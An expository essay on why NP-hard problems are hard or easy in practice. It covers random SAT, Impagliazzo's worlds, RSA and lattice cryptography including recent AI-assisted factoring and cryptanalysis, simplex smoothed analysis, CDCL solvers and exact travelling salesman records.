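A short calculation shows why there should be a change in this region. A random clause is true under a given assignment with probability 7/8, so a formula with αn clauses has on average 2ⁿ·(7/8)^(αn) satisfying assignments. When α exceeds 5.19, this average shrinks towards zero as n grows, so almost every formula beyond that ratio is unsatisfiable. The actual change comes at a lower ratio, because satisfying assignments tend to occur in large groups, so a few formulas with very many of them keep the average up. In 2002 Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina used methods from statistical physics to place the threshold at about 4.27. Nobody has proved this value for 3-SAT, but in 2015 Jian Ding, Allan Sly and Nike Sun proved the corresponding prediction for formulas with sufficiently long clauses.

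When a backtracking solver reports that a formula has no solution, the record of its search amounts to a proof in a simple logical system called resolution. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi showed in 1988 that for almost all random formulas with a fixed ratio above the threshold, every resolution proof is exponentially long. Backtracking solvers must therefore take exponential time on almost all of these formulas, even if P = NP. The result applies only to solvers that work by resolution. The exponent shrinks as the ratio rises, which fits the fall in running time to the right of the peak.

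Less is known about the difficulty of satisfiable formulas. When each clause has k variables and k is large, solutions exist up to about 2ᵏ ln 2 clauses per variable, but the best polynomial-time algorithm that theorists can analyse, by Amin Coja-Oghlan, finds them only up to about 2ᵏ(ln k)/k. Near that lower density, the set of solutions breaks up into a vast number of small clusters that are far apart. David Gamarnik and Madhu Sudan introduced a way to use such gaps to prove limits on algorithms. In their argument, the clauses of a random formula are replaced one at a time until the formula is entirely new. An algorithm whose answer changes only slightly with each replacement would move gradually from a solution of the first formula to an unrelated solution of the last, so it would have to pass through distances at which no solutions exist. Guy Bresler and Brice Huang used a version of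 this argument in 2021 to rule out a broad family of algorithms at about five times Coja-Oghlan's density.

This is not evidence against every algorithm. If each clause instead fixes whether an odd or even number of its variables are true, the solutions form similar clusters, but Gaussian elimination still finds a solution in polynomial time. The argument doesn't cover Gaussian elimination because its answer can change completely when one clause changes. Even for 3-SAT, Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina's threshold calculation led to an algorithm that solved formulas with a million variables at about 4.2 clauses per variable, far larger than backtracking could solve at that ratio.

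Random formulas are also a poor sample of the formulas that engineers want to solve. Solvers that handle industrial formulas with a million variables can fail on unsatisfiable random ones with fewer than a thousand. Difficulty on random 3-SAT is therefore weak evidence of difficulty in practical tasks such as checking a chip design.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with everything theorists could prove about NP, and nobody has yet ruled any of them out. He illustrated them with a contest between the young Carl Friedrich Gauss and a vengeful schoolteacher who wants to set him a problem he can't solve. The teacher has to be able to show the class the answer afterwards, so the problem must have an answer that can be checked.

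| World | What is true there | The teacher's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something just as useful | Gauss solves anything whose answer the class can check |
| Heuristica | Some NP instances are hard, but every NP problem is easy on average | Finding a problem that takes Gauss a day may take the teacher a week |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | The teacher can stump Gauss but can't produce the answer either |
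| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible | The teacher can stump Gauss and then show the answer |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible | By talking aloud in class, the teacher and another pupil can agree on a problem that only Gauss can't solve |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on almost all its outputs. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret while others listen to everything they send. In the table, "on average" means over inputs drawn from any distribution that a fast program can generate.

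Someone who infers from "this problem is NP-hard" that it will be hard in practice usually adds only the assumption that P ≠ NP. That assumption rules out Algorithmica but none of Impagliazzo's other worlds. In Heuristica, a delivery firm could ignore NP-hardness almost entirely, since its customers are not searching for difficult maps. Impagliazzo gives two reasons why NP-hardness could still matter there. First, the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long it took to come up with it. If solving takes twice as long as posing, and each solution leads to the next problem, the total time triples at every round, and after 20 rounds it is 3.5 billion times the original. Second, chip designers want the smallest circuit for a task, and an algorithm that works on most circuits may fail on minimal ones, because they are rare and nobody knows a quick way to sample them.

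In Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania, some problem in NP is hard on average for some distribution. This doesn't imply that the firm's problem is hard on the firm's distribution. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) surveys an average-case counterpart of NP-hardness that Levin and Impagliazzo developed. If certain problems are easy on uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on every distribution that a fast program can generate. But these problems are somewhat artificial, and in 2006 applying the theory to natural ones was still, in the survey's words, an "outstanding open question". This is one reason average-case labels are so scarce.

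The obvious way to rule out Heuristica would be to find a reduction that turns any instance of an NP-hard problem into random-looking instances, because an algorithm for typical cases would then solve all cases. Bogdanov and Trevisan had shown that the most straightforward reductions of this kind can't exist unless a widely believed conjecture, somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, is false. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara got around this obstacle by proving that some NP problem is hard on average if certain NP problems, whose yes-instances have exactly one certificate, can't all be solved in 2^(O(n/log n)) time. This assumption is far stronger than P ≠ NP, but it concerns only the worst case. In 2020 Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass had proved that one-way functions exist if and only if a single natural problem is mildly hard on average for random strings. The problem is to find the length of the shortest program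 that prints a given string within a time limit. These results narrow the gaps between the worlds but don't rule any of them out.

### Machine learning and the promises of P = NP

Impagliazzo thought that in Algorithmica a computer could learn to recognise grammatical English from examples of correct and incorrect sentences. People had tried neural networks for such tasks, but he objected that the approach relied on a much stronger assumption about how simple the task is. Language models have since learned English from examples without anyone showing that P = NP. In *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* (2022), Lance Fortnow observed that machine learning and better optimisation software now deliver much of what people expected from P = NP, while cryptography remains secure. In Algorithmica, such cryptography would be easy to break.

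The combination makes sense because human languages and photographs have regularities that a program can exploit, whereas programs that generate cryptographic keys draw their instances specifically to avoid such regularities. A translation can also be useful without being the best possible one, but an attacker who gets a key 98% right has usually gained little. The same contrast underlies many theorems about the hardness of learning, in which the thing to be learned is in effect a secret key. Fortnow's observation therefore counts against forecasting from what is true of NP as a whole, since many of the tasks that Impagliazzo assigned to Algorithmica turned out not to need it.

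### An NP-hard problem that failed and a factoring problem that hasn't

In cryptography, nearly every key must be hard to break in practice, whatever algorithm is used, often for decades and against an attacker with far more computing power than the user. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman's 1978 public-key scheme seemed to have the right foundation. It uses the subset sum problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total, which Karp had shown to be NP-hard.

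A toy version shows how the scheme works:

1. The receiver picks a secret list in which each number exceeds the sum of those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 14. Subset sum is easy for such lists, because one can always take the largest number that still fits.
2. The receiver multiplies each number by 10 and keeps the remainder after division by 31. This gives 20, 30, 8, 16, which is the public key.
3. To send the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, the sender adds the first, third and fourth public numbers and transmits 44.
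4. The receiver multiplies 44 by 28, which undoes the multiplication by 10, and gets a remainder of 23. Then 23 = 14 + 7 + 2, which reveals the bits.

An eavesdropper who knows only the public list and the total faces an instance of subset sum, which is NP-hard in general. However, every public list is a disguised easy list, and in 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time method of recovering a suitable disguise from the public numbers. Subset sum remained NP-hard, but the scheme did not use its hard instances. The inference therefore failed at the fourth step, from the worst case to the instances met in practice.

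RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which theorists do not believe to be NP-hard. Its public key contains a number N, the product of two large primes, and anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. The yes-or-no version of factoring is to decide whether N has a prime factor no larger than a given number k. The list of N's prime factors is a short certificate for either answer. If this problem were NP-hard, every problem in NP would also have short certificates for its no-answers, which most theorists consider very unlikely.

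The fastest known method for factoring large N is the number field sieve. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives its running time as roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) for n-digit numbers, which is between polynomial and exponential. That estimate rested on unproved conjectures in number theory, and the best proven time was about 2^(√n). In November 2026 Google Research published six AI-generated papers. *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026) cites an industry expert who says they prove the sieve's running time without such conjectures, though nobody had peer-reviewed them at the time. Even if the papers are right, they hardly affect the security of RSA, because cryptographers already chose key sizes on the assumption that the sieve works as well as it appears to.

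### The factoring record and key sizes

The current public factoring record is RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number that Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, factored in September 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, the AI model Claude helped him move the open-source program CADO-NFS to graphics processors (GPUs), and the computation ran for ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, using about 30 GPU-years. Weis stressed that there was no significant algorithmic speed-up. Earlier that month, Eric Lu of the company Cognition had factored the 862-bit RSA-260, also with the number field sieve and help from AI agents. That computation took 4,900 GPU-days and cost about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The record before RSA-260 was RSA-250, factored in 2020.

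Cryptographers set key sizes by extrapolating from such computations. Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are needed to update key-size recommendations. The standard estimate of the sieve's running time is exp(1.923·(ln N)^(1/3)·(ln ln N)^(2/3)), leaving out a correction that approaches zero as N grows. By this formula, RSA-896 should take 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260. The reported computing times differ by a factor of 2.2, which is good agreement given that the two computations used different programs and machines.

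By the formula, factoring one of the 2048-bit keys now in common use would take about 35 billion times the work of factoring RSA-896, or a trillion GPU-years. Ten million GPUs would need 100,000 years. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, uses a different scale and estimates roughly 10¹⁰ times the effort of RSA-260. The difference between the estimates hardly matters, because both put 2048-bit keys far out of reach. But Weis considers older 1024-bit keys increasingly vulnerable to anyone with a large data centre.

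Extrapolations of this kind assume that nobody will find a better algorithm. In 1977 Rivest estimated that factoring a certain 129-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers did it in 1994 with a method that hadn't existed when he made the estimate. Impagliazzo, writing the following year, saw no theoretical reason why factoring should be intractable. He attributed people's confidence in its difficulty to "our ignorance of any good method" and thought it impossible to choose key sizes that would be safe for 20 years. This was too pessimistic. Thirty-one years later, nobody has publicly factored a general 1024-bit key, and no published classical algorithm for general numbers has a substantially better growth rate than the number field sieve.

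In November 2026 rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. Aaronson mentioned the rumours in a comment on his blog, but *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that he later struck out the comment and asked people not to treat it as confirmation. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found no public evidence of a practical break. Such an algorithm might also be too slow to be practical at real key sizes, like the galactic algorithms for matrix multiplication.

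A quantum computer is the better-documented threat, because Shor's algorithm is public and only a machine large enough to run it is missing. Estimates of the required size have fallen quickly. Chip.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) lists 20 million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) in 2019, fewer than a million in 2025 and 22,593 in 2026. The last figure comes from an unreviewed study by Alice & Bob, a company that builds quantum computers, and assumes that one type of error occurs in each qubit about once a century. If that error occurs once an hour, the estimate doubles to 45,000. These estimates are for hypothetical machines with different designs. Cook notes that actual quantum computers can't yet factor 21 "without cheating".

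Attackers may also be able to avoid factoring. In autumn 2026, researchers in San Diego and Nancy presented a way to forge RSA signatures without finding the private key. The attacker needs access to a service that applies the key to arbitrary numbers without padding, the extra formatting that most RSA systems add. After a large number of such queries, the attacker can use a variant of the number field sieve to produce new signatures offline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, this takes 2⁶⁵ operations instead of 2⁸⁰ for a 1024-bit key, and 2⁹⁰ instead of 2¹¹² for a 2048-bit key. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the team carried out the 1024-bit attack in about 1,380 core-years, while factoring would take an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000. Common signature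 schemes don't give attackers this access. But for schemes that do, even a proof that factoring is hard would not have proved them secure.

### Lattices and SIKE

Lattice cryptography has the strongest theoretical support of any practical public-key method. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and finding short distances between its points appears to be hard. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that an algorithm for random instances of a certain lattice problem would solve a related problem on every lattice. Oded Regev proved a similar result in 2005 for learning with errors, the task of recovering a list of secret numbers from linear equations that each contain a small random error. An algorithm that solves typical instances of this task would yield a quantum algorithm for finding approximately shortest vectors in any lattice. Such results guarantee that random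 keys can't be systematically easy unless the worst case is easy too, a guarantee that Merkle and Hellman lacked.

The guarantee has limits. The worst-case problem is an approximation problem that theorists do not believe is NP-hard at the accuracy involved. The reductions also lose so much efficiency that they guarantee little or no security at practical key sizes, so designers choose those sizes from estimates of the computing resources the best known attacks would need. The 2024 American standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them faster but which attackers might be able to exploit.

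On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that has a better growth rate than earlier attacks on some of the problems behind both standards. At real key sizes, it is much slower than existing attacks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), the company expressed less long-term confidence in structured lattices and, because of three accompanying papers, more confidence in unstructured ones. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, an independent panel of 21 cryptographers, called the required computation "galactic". The panel nevertheless expects improvements soon and recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics. That seems sensible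 because an attack with a better growth rate, though no threat by itself, shows that the structure is exploitable in principle.

SIKE had no comparable worst-case guarantee. It was a key-exchange scheme that relied on the difficulty of finding certain maps between elliptic curves, and its core idea dated from 2011. In July 2022, weeks after SIKE reached the fourth round of public review by the US standards agency NIST, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997 and extra information that SIKE's users exchange. The general problem of finding such maps remains hard, as far as anyone knows.

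### What supports trust in a scheme

Class membership can't explain which of these schemes survived. Merkle and Hellman's scheme was based on an NP-hard problem and was broken within four years, while RSA has lasted almost fifty without relying on a problem known to be NP-hard. People trust RSA because many capable researchers have tried to factor large numbers and failed, and because the computation their best method requires has grown as predicted. But SIKE also withstood attack for eleven years before it was broken, so the number of years can't be all that matters.

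Failed attempts to break a scheme are stronger evidence that it is secure when they are independent. Suppose a scheme has a 50% chance of having a practical break, and a competent team would find a break 30% of the time if one existed. If ten teams fail independently, the odds of a break fall from 1 to about 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, a probability of about 3%. If all ten use the same methods and so succeed or fail together, the probability falls only to 41%. SIKE was probably closer to the second case. Most of its analysts estimated the computing resources that known kinds of search would need, and few looked at it with the geometry that Castryck and Decru used to break it. Factoring, by contrast, has drawn people from number theory, algorithm design, hardware engineering and intelligence agencies.

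If AI companies announce only their successful attacks, outsiders can't tell whether a scheme without a reported break has resisted a serious attempt or has never faced one. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, has urged these companies to publish their unsuccessful attempts. He did so after Anthropic's researchers developed an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme, with an AI model. HAWK's designers withdrew it from NIST's process on 29 July 2026, a day after Anthropic's report.

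Complexity theory still contributes a lot. Reductions let cryptographers concentrate their attacks on a few central problems instead of examining every scheme separately, and lattice reductions rule out the kind of weakness that Shamir found in Merkle and Hellman's keys. But reductions don't cover the other parts of a real system. Gwern considers the exact difficulty of factoring "among the least of the factors" that often determine whether a system is secure, and points to methods revealed in Edward Snowden's leaks. The US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapped private cables between data centres, and obtained keys by legal orders or theft, none of which required solving a hard mathematical problem.

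## Why large instances of NP-hard problems are often solved

Unlike cryptographers, who deliberately choose hard instances, chip designers and delivery firms take whatever instances their work produces. Programs often solve these at sizes where the worst case would be infeasible. The best-studied example of a gap between worst-case and practical speed is the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. Linear programming is in P, so the exponential worst case is a property of the algorithm, not the problem. But the programs that solve large travelling salesman instances use the simplex method as a component, and theorists have spent fifty years trying to explain why it is fast in practice.

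### The simplex method and the Klee–Minty examples

A linear program consists of a weighted sum of variables to maximise and a list of linear inequalities that the variables must satisfy. For example, a bakery might maximise its profit from bread and cakes with limited flour and oven time. With two variables, the permitted points usually form a polygon, and with d variables they form a d-dimensional solid with flat sides. No permitted point is better than the best corner, so the simplex method starts at one corner and moves along edges to better corners until no neighbouring corner is better. Each move is called a pivot, and a pivot rule determines which neighbour to move to. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) reports that the number of pivots in practice grows roughly linearly with the dimensions of the program.

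In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs on which the simplex method takes exponentially many pivots. The goal is to maximise the last variable, x_d. The first variable lies between 0 and 1, and each later variable x_j lies between εx_(j−1) and 1 − εx_(j−1), for some fixed ε below 1/2. With two variables and ε = 1/4, a rule that always changes the lowest-numbered variable it can visits all four corners, going from (0, 0) to (1, 1/4), (1, 3/4) and finally (0, 1), even though the best corner, (0, 1), is next to the start. Each further variable doubles the number of corners, and the path still visits them all, so 50 variables require about 10¹⁵ pivots. Theorists have since found similar examples for almost every major pivot rule.

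### Smoothed analysis and its critics

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers proved that the simplex method takes polynomially many pivots on average for several kinds of random linear program. Real programs have recognisable structure that random ones lack, so these results explained little about practice. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two kinds of analysis:

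1. An adversary picks any linear program with d variables and n inequalities, scaled so that the numbers in each inequality form a vector of length at most 1.
2. Random noise from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ changes every number in the inequalities independently.
3. The smoothed complexity is the expected running time on the noisy program when the adversary has made the worst possible choice.

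As σ shrinks to zero, smoothed complexity becomes worst-case complexity, and for large σ it becomes an average over random programs. If smoothed complexity is low for small σ, nearly all the programs close to a slow one are fast.

Spielman and Teng proved a bound of O(σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶), which is polynomial in n, d and 1/σ. It is too large to predict running times, since n⁸⁶ is already 10⁸⁶ for ten inequalities. Later work lowered the exponents, and Bach and Huiberts reached O(σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4)) pivots. Making the noise a hundred times smaller multiplies the original bound by 10⁶⁰ and the new one by 10. Bach and Huiberts also proved that no simplex method can depend much less on σ, although their proof uses programs with about (4/σ)ᵈ inequalities. The new bound is still far above the pivot counts seen in practice. For 100 variables, 1,000 inequalities and σ = 0.01, its main term is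 about 90 million pivots if the constant factor is 1, whereas linear growth would put the count somewhere in the thousands.

Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, argue that smoothed analysis doesn't describe real linear programs. In most of these, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but Gaussian noise makes every entry non-zero. If the noise changes only the non-zero entries, the long Klee–Minty path survives small changes under one standard pivot rule, so these bad instances are not isolated among sparse programs. Smoothed analysis also seems to predict that noisier data make the simplex method faster, but software manuals recommend the highest available precision because rounding can slow a solver down. Independent noise can also change a real program drastically. In one constraint of PILOT4, a standard test program, random changes of 0.1% to the non-round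 coefficients make the original solution miss the required value by an average of 150%.

Bach and colleagues' alternative, "by-the-book analysis", models the software as well as its input. They chose their assumptions after reading textbooks, source code and manuals and interviewing developers of several solvers. Practical solvers accept a solution that violates a constraint by less than a small tolerance, and they may shift the constraints' limits slightly at random to avoid getting stuck. Using a model with such features and an assumption about how users scale their data, Bach and colleagues proved that a simplex method takes polynomial expected time. This explanation is better than Spielman and Teng's because the random changes come from the solver, where anyone can check for them, and it doesn't require assuming that the bakery's figures are noisy.

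### Clause learning in SAT solvers

No polynomial-time algorithm is known for SAT, but engineers use large SAT formulas to check designs for bugs. *Substructure in SAT* (Williams, 2013) gives an example with a million variables and five million clauses. According to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (Li, Chung and colleagues, 2021), the largest industrial instances that solvers handle easily have tens of millions of variables. Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which adds a new clause to the formula whenever a series of guesses leads to a contradiction.

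A small formula is enough to show the method. Here ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or":

- Clause 1: ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ d
- Clause 2: ¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d
- Clause 3: c ∨ d
- Clause 4: ¬a ∨ c ∨ ¬d
- Clause 5: a ∨ b

A solver that guesses "true" for the variables in alphabetical order proceeds as follows:

1. It sets a to true. This doesn't force the value of any other variable, so it goes on to set b and then c to true.
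2. Clause 1 now forces d to be true and clause 2 forces it to be false, which is a contradiction.
3. Whatever the value of d, clauses 1 and 2 can both hold only if a or c is false. The solver therefore adds the clause ¬a ∨ ¬c. Because b played no part in the contradiction, it withdraws its guesses for both c and b.
4. With a still true, the new clause forces c to be false. Clause 3 then forces d to be true, which violates clause 4. Together these clauses imply ¬a, so the solver adds that as well.
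5. With a false, clause 5 forces b to be true. Setting c to true satisfies everything that is left.

Plain backtracking would try b = false before changing a, and reach the same two contradictions again. If there were 20 variables like b between a and c, it would reach about two million contradictions, while the clause-learning solver would still reach two. *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers* (2026) reports an exponential gap between clause learning and plain backtracking (DPLL).

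### Pigeonhole formulas

These solvers can also fail on very small formulas. A pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. It has a variable for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, a clause for each pigeon requiring it to be in some hole, and a clause for each hole and pair of pigeons preventing them from sharing it. With 12 holes, there are 156 variables and 949 clauses. The formula is obviously unsatisfiable, but an ordinary CDCL solver typically gets stuck at around this size or a little above.

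Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long. CDCL solvers, like plain backtracking ones, work by resolution, so they need exponential time on pigeonhole formulas however well they choose their branches. In *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026) count this among the cases where theory explains a solver's failure.

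Nobody could have predicted this failure from the NP-hardness of SAT, because SAT also includes the industrial formulas that solvers finish in minutes. Haken's theorem identifies the formulas and the kind of algorithm that will fail on them, and it doesn't assume P ≠ NP. But it covers only those formulas and that kind of algorithm. In 1976 Stephen Cook had already found short proofs of the pigeonhole principle in a system that can also introduce new variables as abbreviations, and a program that can count pigeons and holes needs almost no time.

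Results of this kind are also more useful for predicting when a solver will fail than when it will succeed. A solver can finish quickly only if a short resolution proof exists, and even then it has to find a short proof, which is NP-hard.

### Which structure makes industrial formulas easy

The usual explanation for the solvers' success is that real instances are structured. But pigeonhole formulas and Klee–Minty programs are extremely regular, and standard algorithms can take exponential time on them, so structure in general can't be what makes an instance easy. Until someone names the structure and measures it independently of the running time, the explanation can't be tested, because the only evidence that a formula has the structure is that a solver finishes it quickly.

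Szeider (2022) distinguishes researchers who look for a property of formulas that guarantees a fast algorithm even in the worst case from those who look for one that correlates with the running times of actual solvers. Li and colleagues want a property that does both. They set three tests for the second kind of property: it should take different values in industrial and random formulas, it should correlate with running time, and changing it while keeping the rest of the formula as constant as possible should change the running time.

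One possible explanation is that these instances have small backdoors. A backdoor is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, leave a formula that a fast algorithm can solve. If a backdoor has k variables, a program given the backdoor can try all 2ᵏ settings and solve what remains each time. This is an example of parameterised complexity, in which the running time may grow exponentially with some parameter k but only polynomially with the size of the instance. Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman, who introduced backdoors in 2003, found a 12-variable backdoor in a planning formula with 6,783 variables, which leaves 4,096 settings to try. However, Singh and colleagues later reported that industrial formulas often have large backdoors and that backdoor size correlates only weakly with CDCL running time.

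Treewidth provides a similar guarantee. A formula's variables form a network in which two variables are linked if they share a clause, and treewidth measures how far this network is from being a tree. An algorithm that works through the network piece by piece takes time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the length of the formula. However, many industrial formulas are easy to solve even though their treewidth is large.

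Community structure correlated better with running time. Modularity measures how much more often variables share clauses within groups than they would if the connections were random. It tends to be close to 1 for industrial formulas and close to 0 for random ones, and solvers tend to be faster when it is high. However, other researchers constructed formulas with high modularity that have only exponentially long resolution proofs. Li and colleagues responded by dividing the groups into smaller groups and measuring properties of the whole hierarchy. Among 10,869 formulas, they could use these measurements to identify the type of formula with about 99% accuracy, and a regression model based on them explained 83% of the variation in running time. The measurements are therefore useful for prediction, but the corresponding theorems need assumptions that real formulas don't meet.

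Most of this evidence came from collections of unrelated formulas, which can't show how running time grows. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) generated 100 formulas from each of 766 hardware-checking tasks. The K-th formula is satisfiable if the circuit can reach a forbidden state after K clock cycles, so it contains K linked copies of the circuit. The researchers solved each formula with CaDiCaL, a modern CDCL solver, and fitted curves to the running times.

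| Best-fitting growth with K | Number of tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 43% |
| Polynomial but faster than linear | 268 | 35% |
| Exponential | 148 | 19% |
| Unclassified | 17 | 2% |

So growth looked exponential for almost one in five of these real engineering tasks. A hundred points can't establish whether that growth continues, and the team had switched off features that normally simplify the formula or delete old clauses, so a solver in everyday use might do better. Still, the result counts against treating industrial instances as a single easy class, and against the older explanations. Modularity was high for both the linear and the exponential tasks. Treewidth doesn't distinguish them either, because each copy of the circuit is linked only to the next, so the running time of an algorithm based on treewidth would grow linearly with K on every task, though the time per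 copy could be enormous.

Zhang and colleagues favour a different explanation, the proofdoor, which Singh and colleagues had introduced. A proofdoor is a way of cutting an unsatisfiable formula into consecutive chunks, with a summary at each cut. Each summary must follow from the chunks before the cut, mention only variables that occur on both sides, and contradict the chunks after the cut. For example, suppose a circuit contains a counter that starts at zero and goes up by two every cycle, and the forbidden state is an odd number. "The last binary digit is 0" is then a sufficient summary after every cycle. A solver that learns this one clause for each cycle can ignore the counter's earlier values, so its work grows linearly with the number of cycles, K.

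Singh and colleagues proved that a formula with n variables has a resolution proof of size O(n·3^(w+s)·k·c). Here k is the number of chunks, and c is the largest number of clauses in a summary. The exponent depends on w, which measures how far each chunk is from a simple chain, and s, the number of clauses from one summary needed to derive any clause of the next. The size is polynomial if k and c grow at most in proportion to n, and w and s at most in proportion to log n. An idealised CDCL solver that always guesses well can then find a proof in polynomial time. However, the bound can still be a high-degree polynomial, about n^6.2 when w and s both equal log₂ n and k and c both equal n.

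In the hardware tests, the solver usually derived small summaries in order on the linear tasks. On the exponential tasks, the summaries grew exponentially, and the solver typically didn't derive them in order. Further support came from scrambling, which usually means renaming a formula's variables and reordering its clauses. This doesn't change the formula's treewidth, its modularity or the size of its smallest backdoor, but scrambled versions of the linear tasks took longer and had larger summaries. Properties of the unlabelled formula alone can't explain these increases, which apparently occurred because the solver now considered the variables in a worse order.

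The proofdoor is the most specific of these explanations, and so far it fits the data best. But Vijay Ganesh's group both proposed it and ran the main test, which used one kind of formula. It is also of limited use to an engineer who wants to know in advance whether a check will finish. Deciding whether a formula cut into given chunks has a proofdoor within given limits is NP-hard, and one standard way of extracting the summaries starts from a finished proof. The engineer would probably do better to time the solver on small values of K and extrapolate.

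### Exact solutions of the travelling salesman problem

Researchers can explain more precisely why large instances of the travelling salesman problem can be solved. Record computations combine a search for short tours with a lower bound from linear programming, and they stop when the length of the best tour found equals the bound. The linear program gives each link between two cities a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means the tour uses the link and 0 means it doesn't. The values of the links at each city must add up to 2, since a tour arrives once and leaves once. Every tour satisfies this rule, so the program's minimum total length, with each link weighted by its value, can't exceed the length of the shortest tour.

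Suppose there are six cities in two groups of three, with distances of 1 within a group and 10 between groups. The shortest solution makes a separate triangle of each group, with a total length of 6. That isn't a tour, so the program adds another rule that all tours obey, namely that the links leaving either group must add up to at least 2. This raises the minimum length to 24. A tour of length 24 exists (two links across and two within each group), so that tour is the shortest, which the program can establish without comparing all 60 tours.

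On large instances, the program adds many such rules, called cutting planes, and solves a new linear program each time. The University of Waterloo team used the simplex method to solve these linear programs for an 85,900-city instance. When new rules stop helping, the program branches by splitting the remaining tours into two sets, for example those that use a certain link and those that don't. It can discard a set once the lower bound for that set reaches the length of the best known tour.

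The first notable success was solving a 49-city instance in 1954. The times below come from three University of Waterloo sources: *Solution of a 15,112-city TSP* for the German cities, *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* for the 85,900-city instance, and *korea81998 Computation* for the rest. Each time is the total across all processors, which differed in speed.

| Instance | Solved | Subproblems after branching | Processor time |
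|---|---|---|---|
| 15,112 German cities | 2001 | not listed | 22.6 years |
| 85,900 cities | 2006 | not listed | 136 years |
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 South Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

The South Korean bar tour is the largest travelling salesman instance with road-map distances that anyone has solved exactly. University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* puts the number of possible tours at about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. It also quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years for 22 cities. Checking every tour at a billion a second would take about that long, but Bellman's algorithm would take about two seconds.

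For the Korean bars, the team spent longer finding cutting planes and tested 16 ways of splitting the tours before each branching. These changes probably explain much of the drop in the number of subproblems, but the team acknowledges that it may have been lucky with this instance and can't run enough trials to find out.

Size is a poor guide to difficulty here. University of Waterloo's *hyg109399* describes a shortest tour of 109,399 stars, using straight-line distances in three dimensions, that took 127.7 days of computing. The UK pubs tour has fewer than half as many stops but took about 700 times as long. The team has also solved an instance with 119,614 stars, though according to University of Waterloo's *hyg119614* it splits into two separate problems. For 250,000 stars, University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists a tour with a proven margin of error but no proof that it is the shortest.

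The gap between the linear program's lower bound and the length of the shortest tour matters more. On typical maps, the rules about groups of cities bring the bound to within about 1% of that length, so relatively little work remains for further cutting planes and branching. To test this, Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong constructed maps on which the shortest tour is nearly a third longer than the bound from those rules. Concorde, the program behind the records above, took several days on one of their maps with 200 cities, more than a million times as long as it took on a standard test instance of similar size.

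Even on maps where the problem is easier to solve, most of the work goes into proving that a tour is the shortest. Keld Helsgaun, who specialises in finding short tours, received the Korean distances on 10 December 2024 and by the next day had a tour of 15,386,177 seconds, or about 178 days of walking. The computations continued until March 2025 and proved that no other order of the bars would be faster.

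## Approximate answers and substitute tasks

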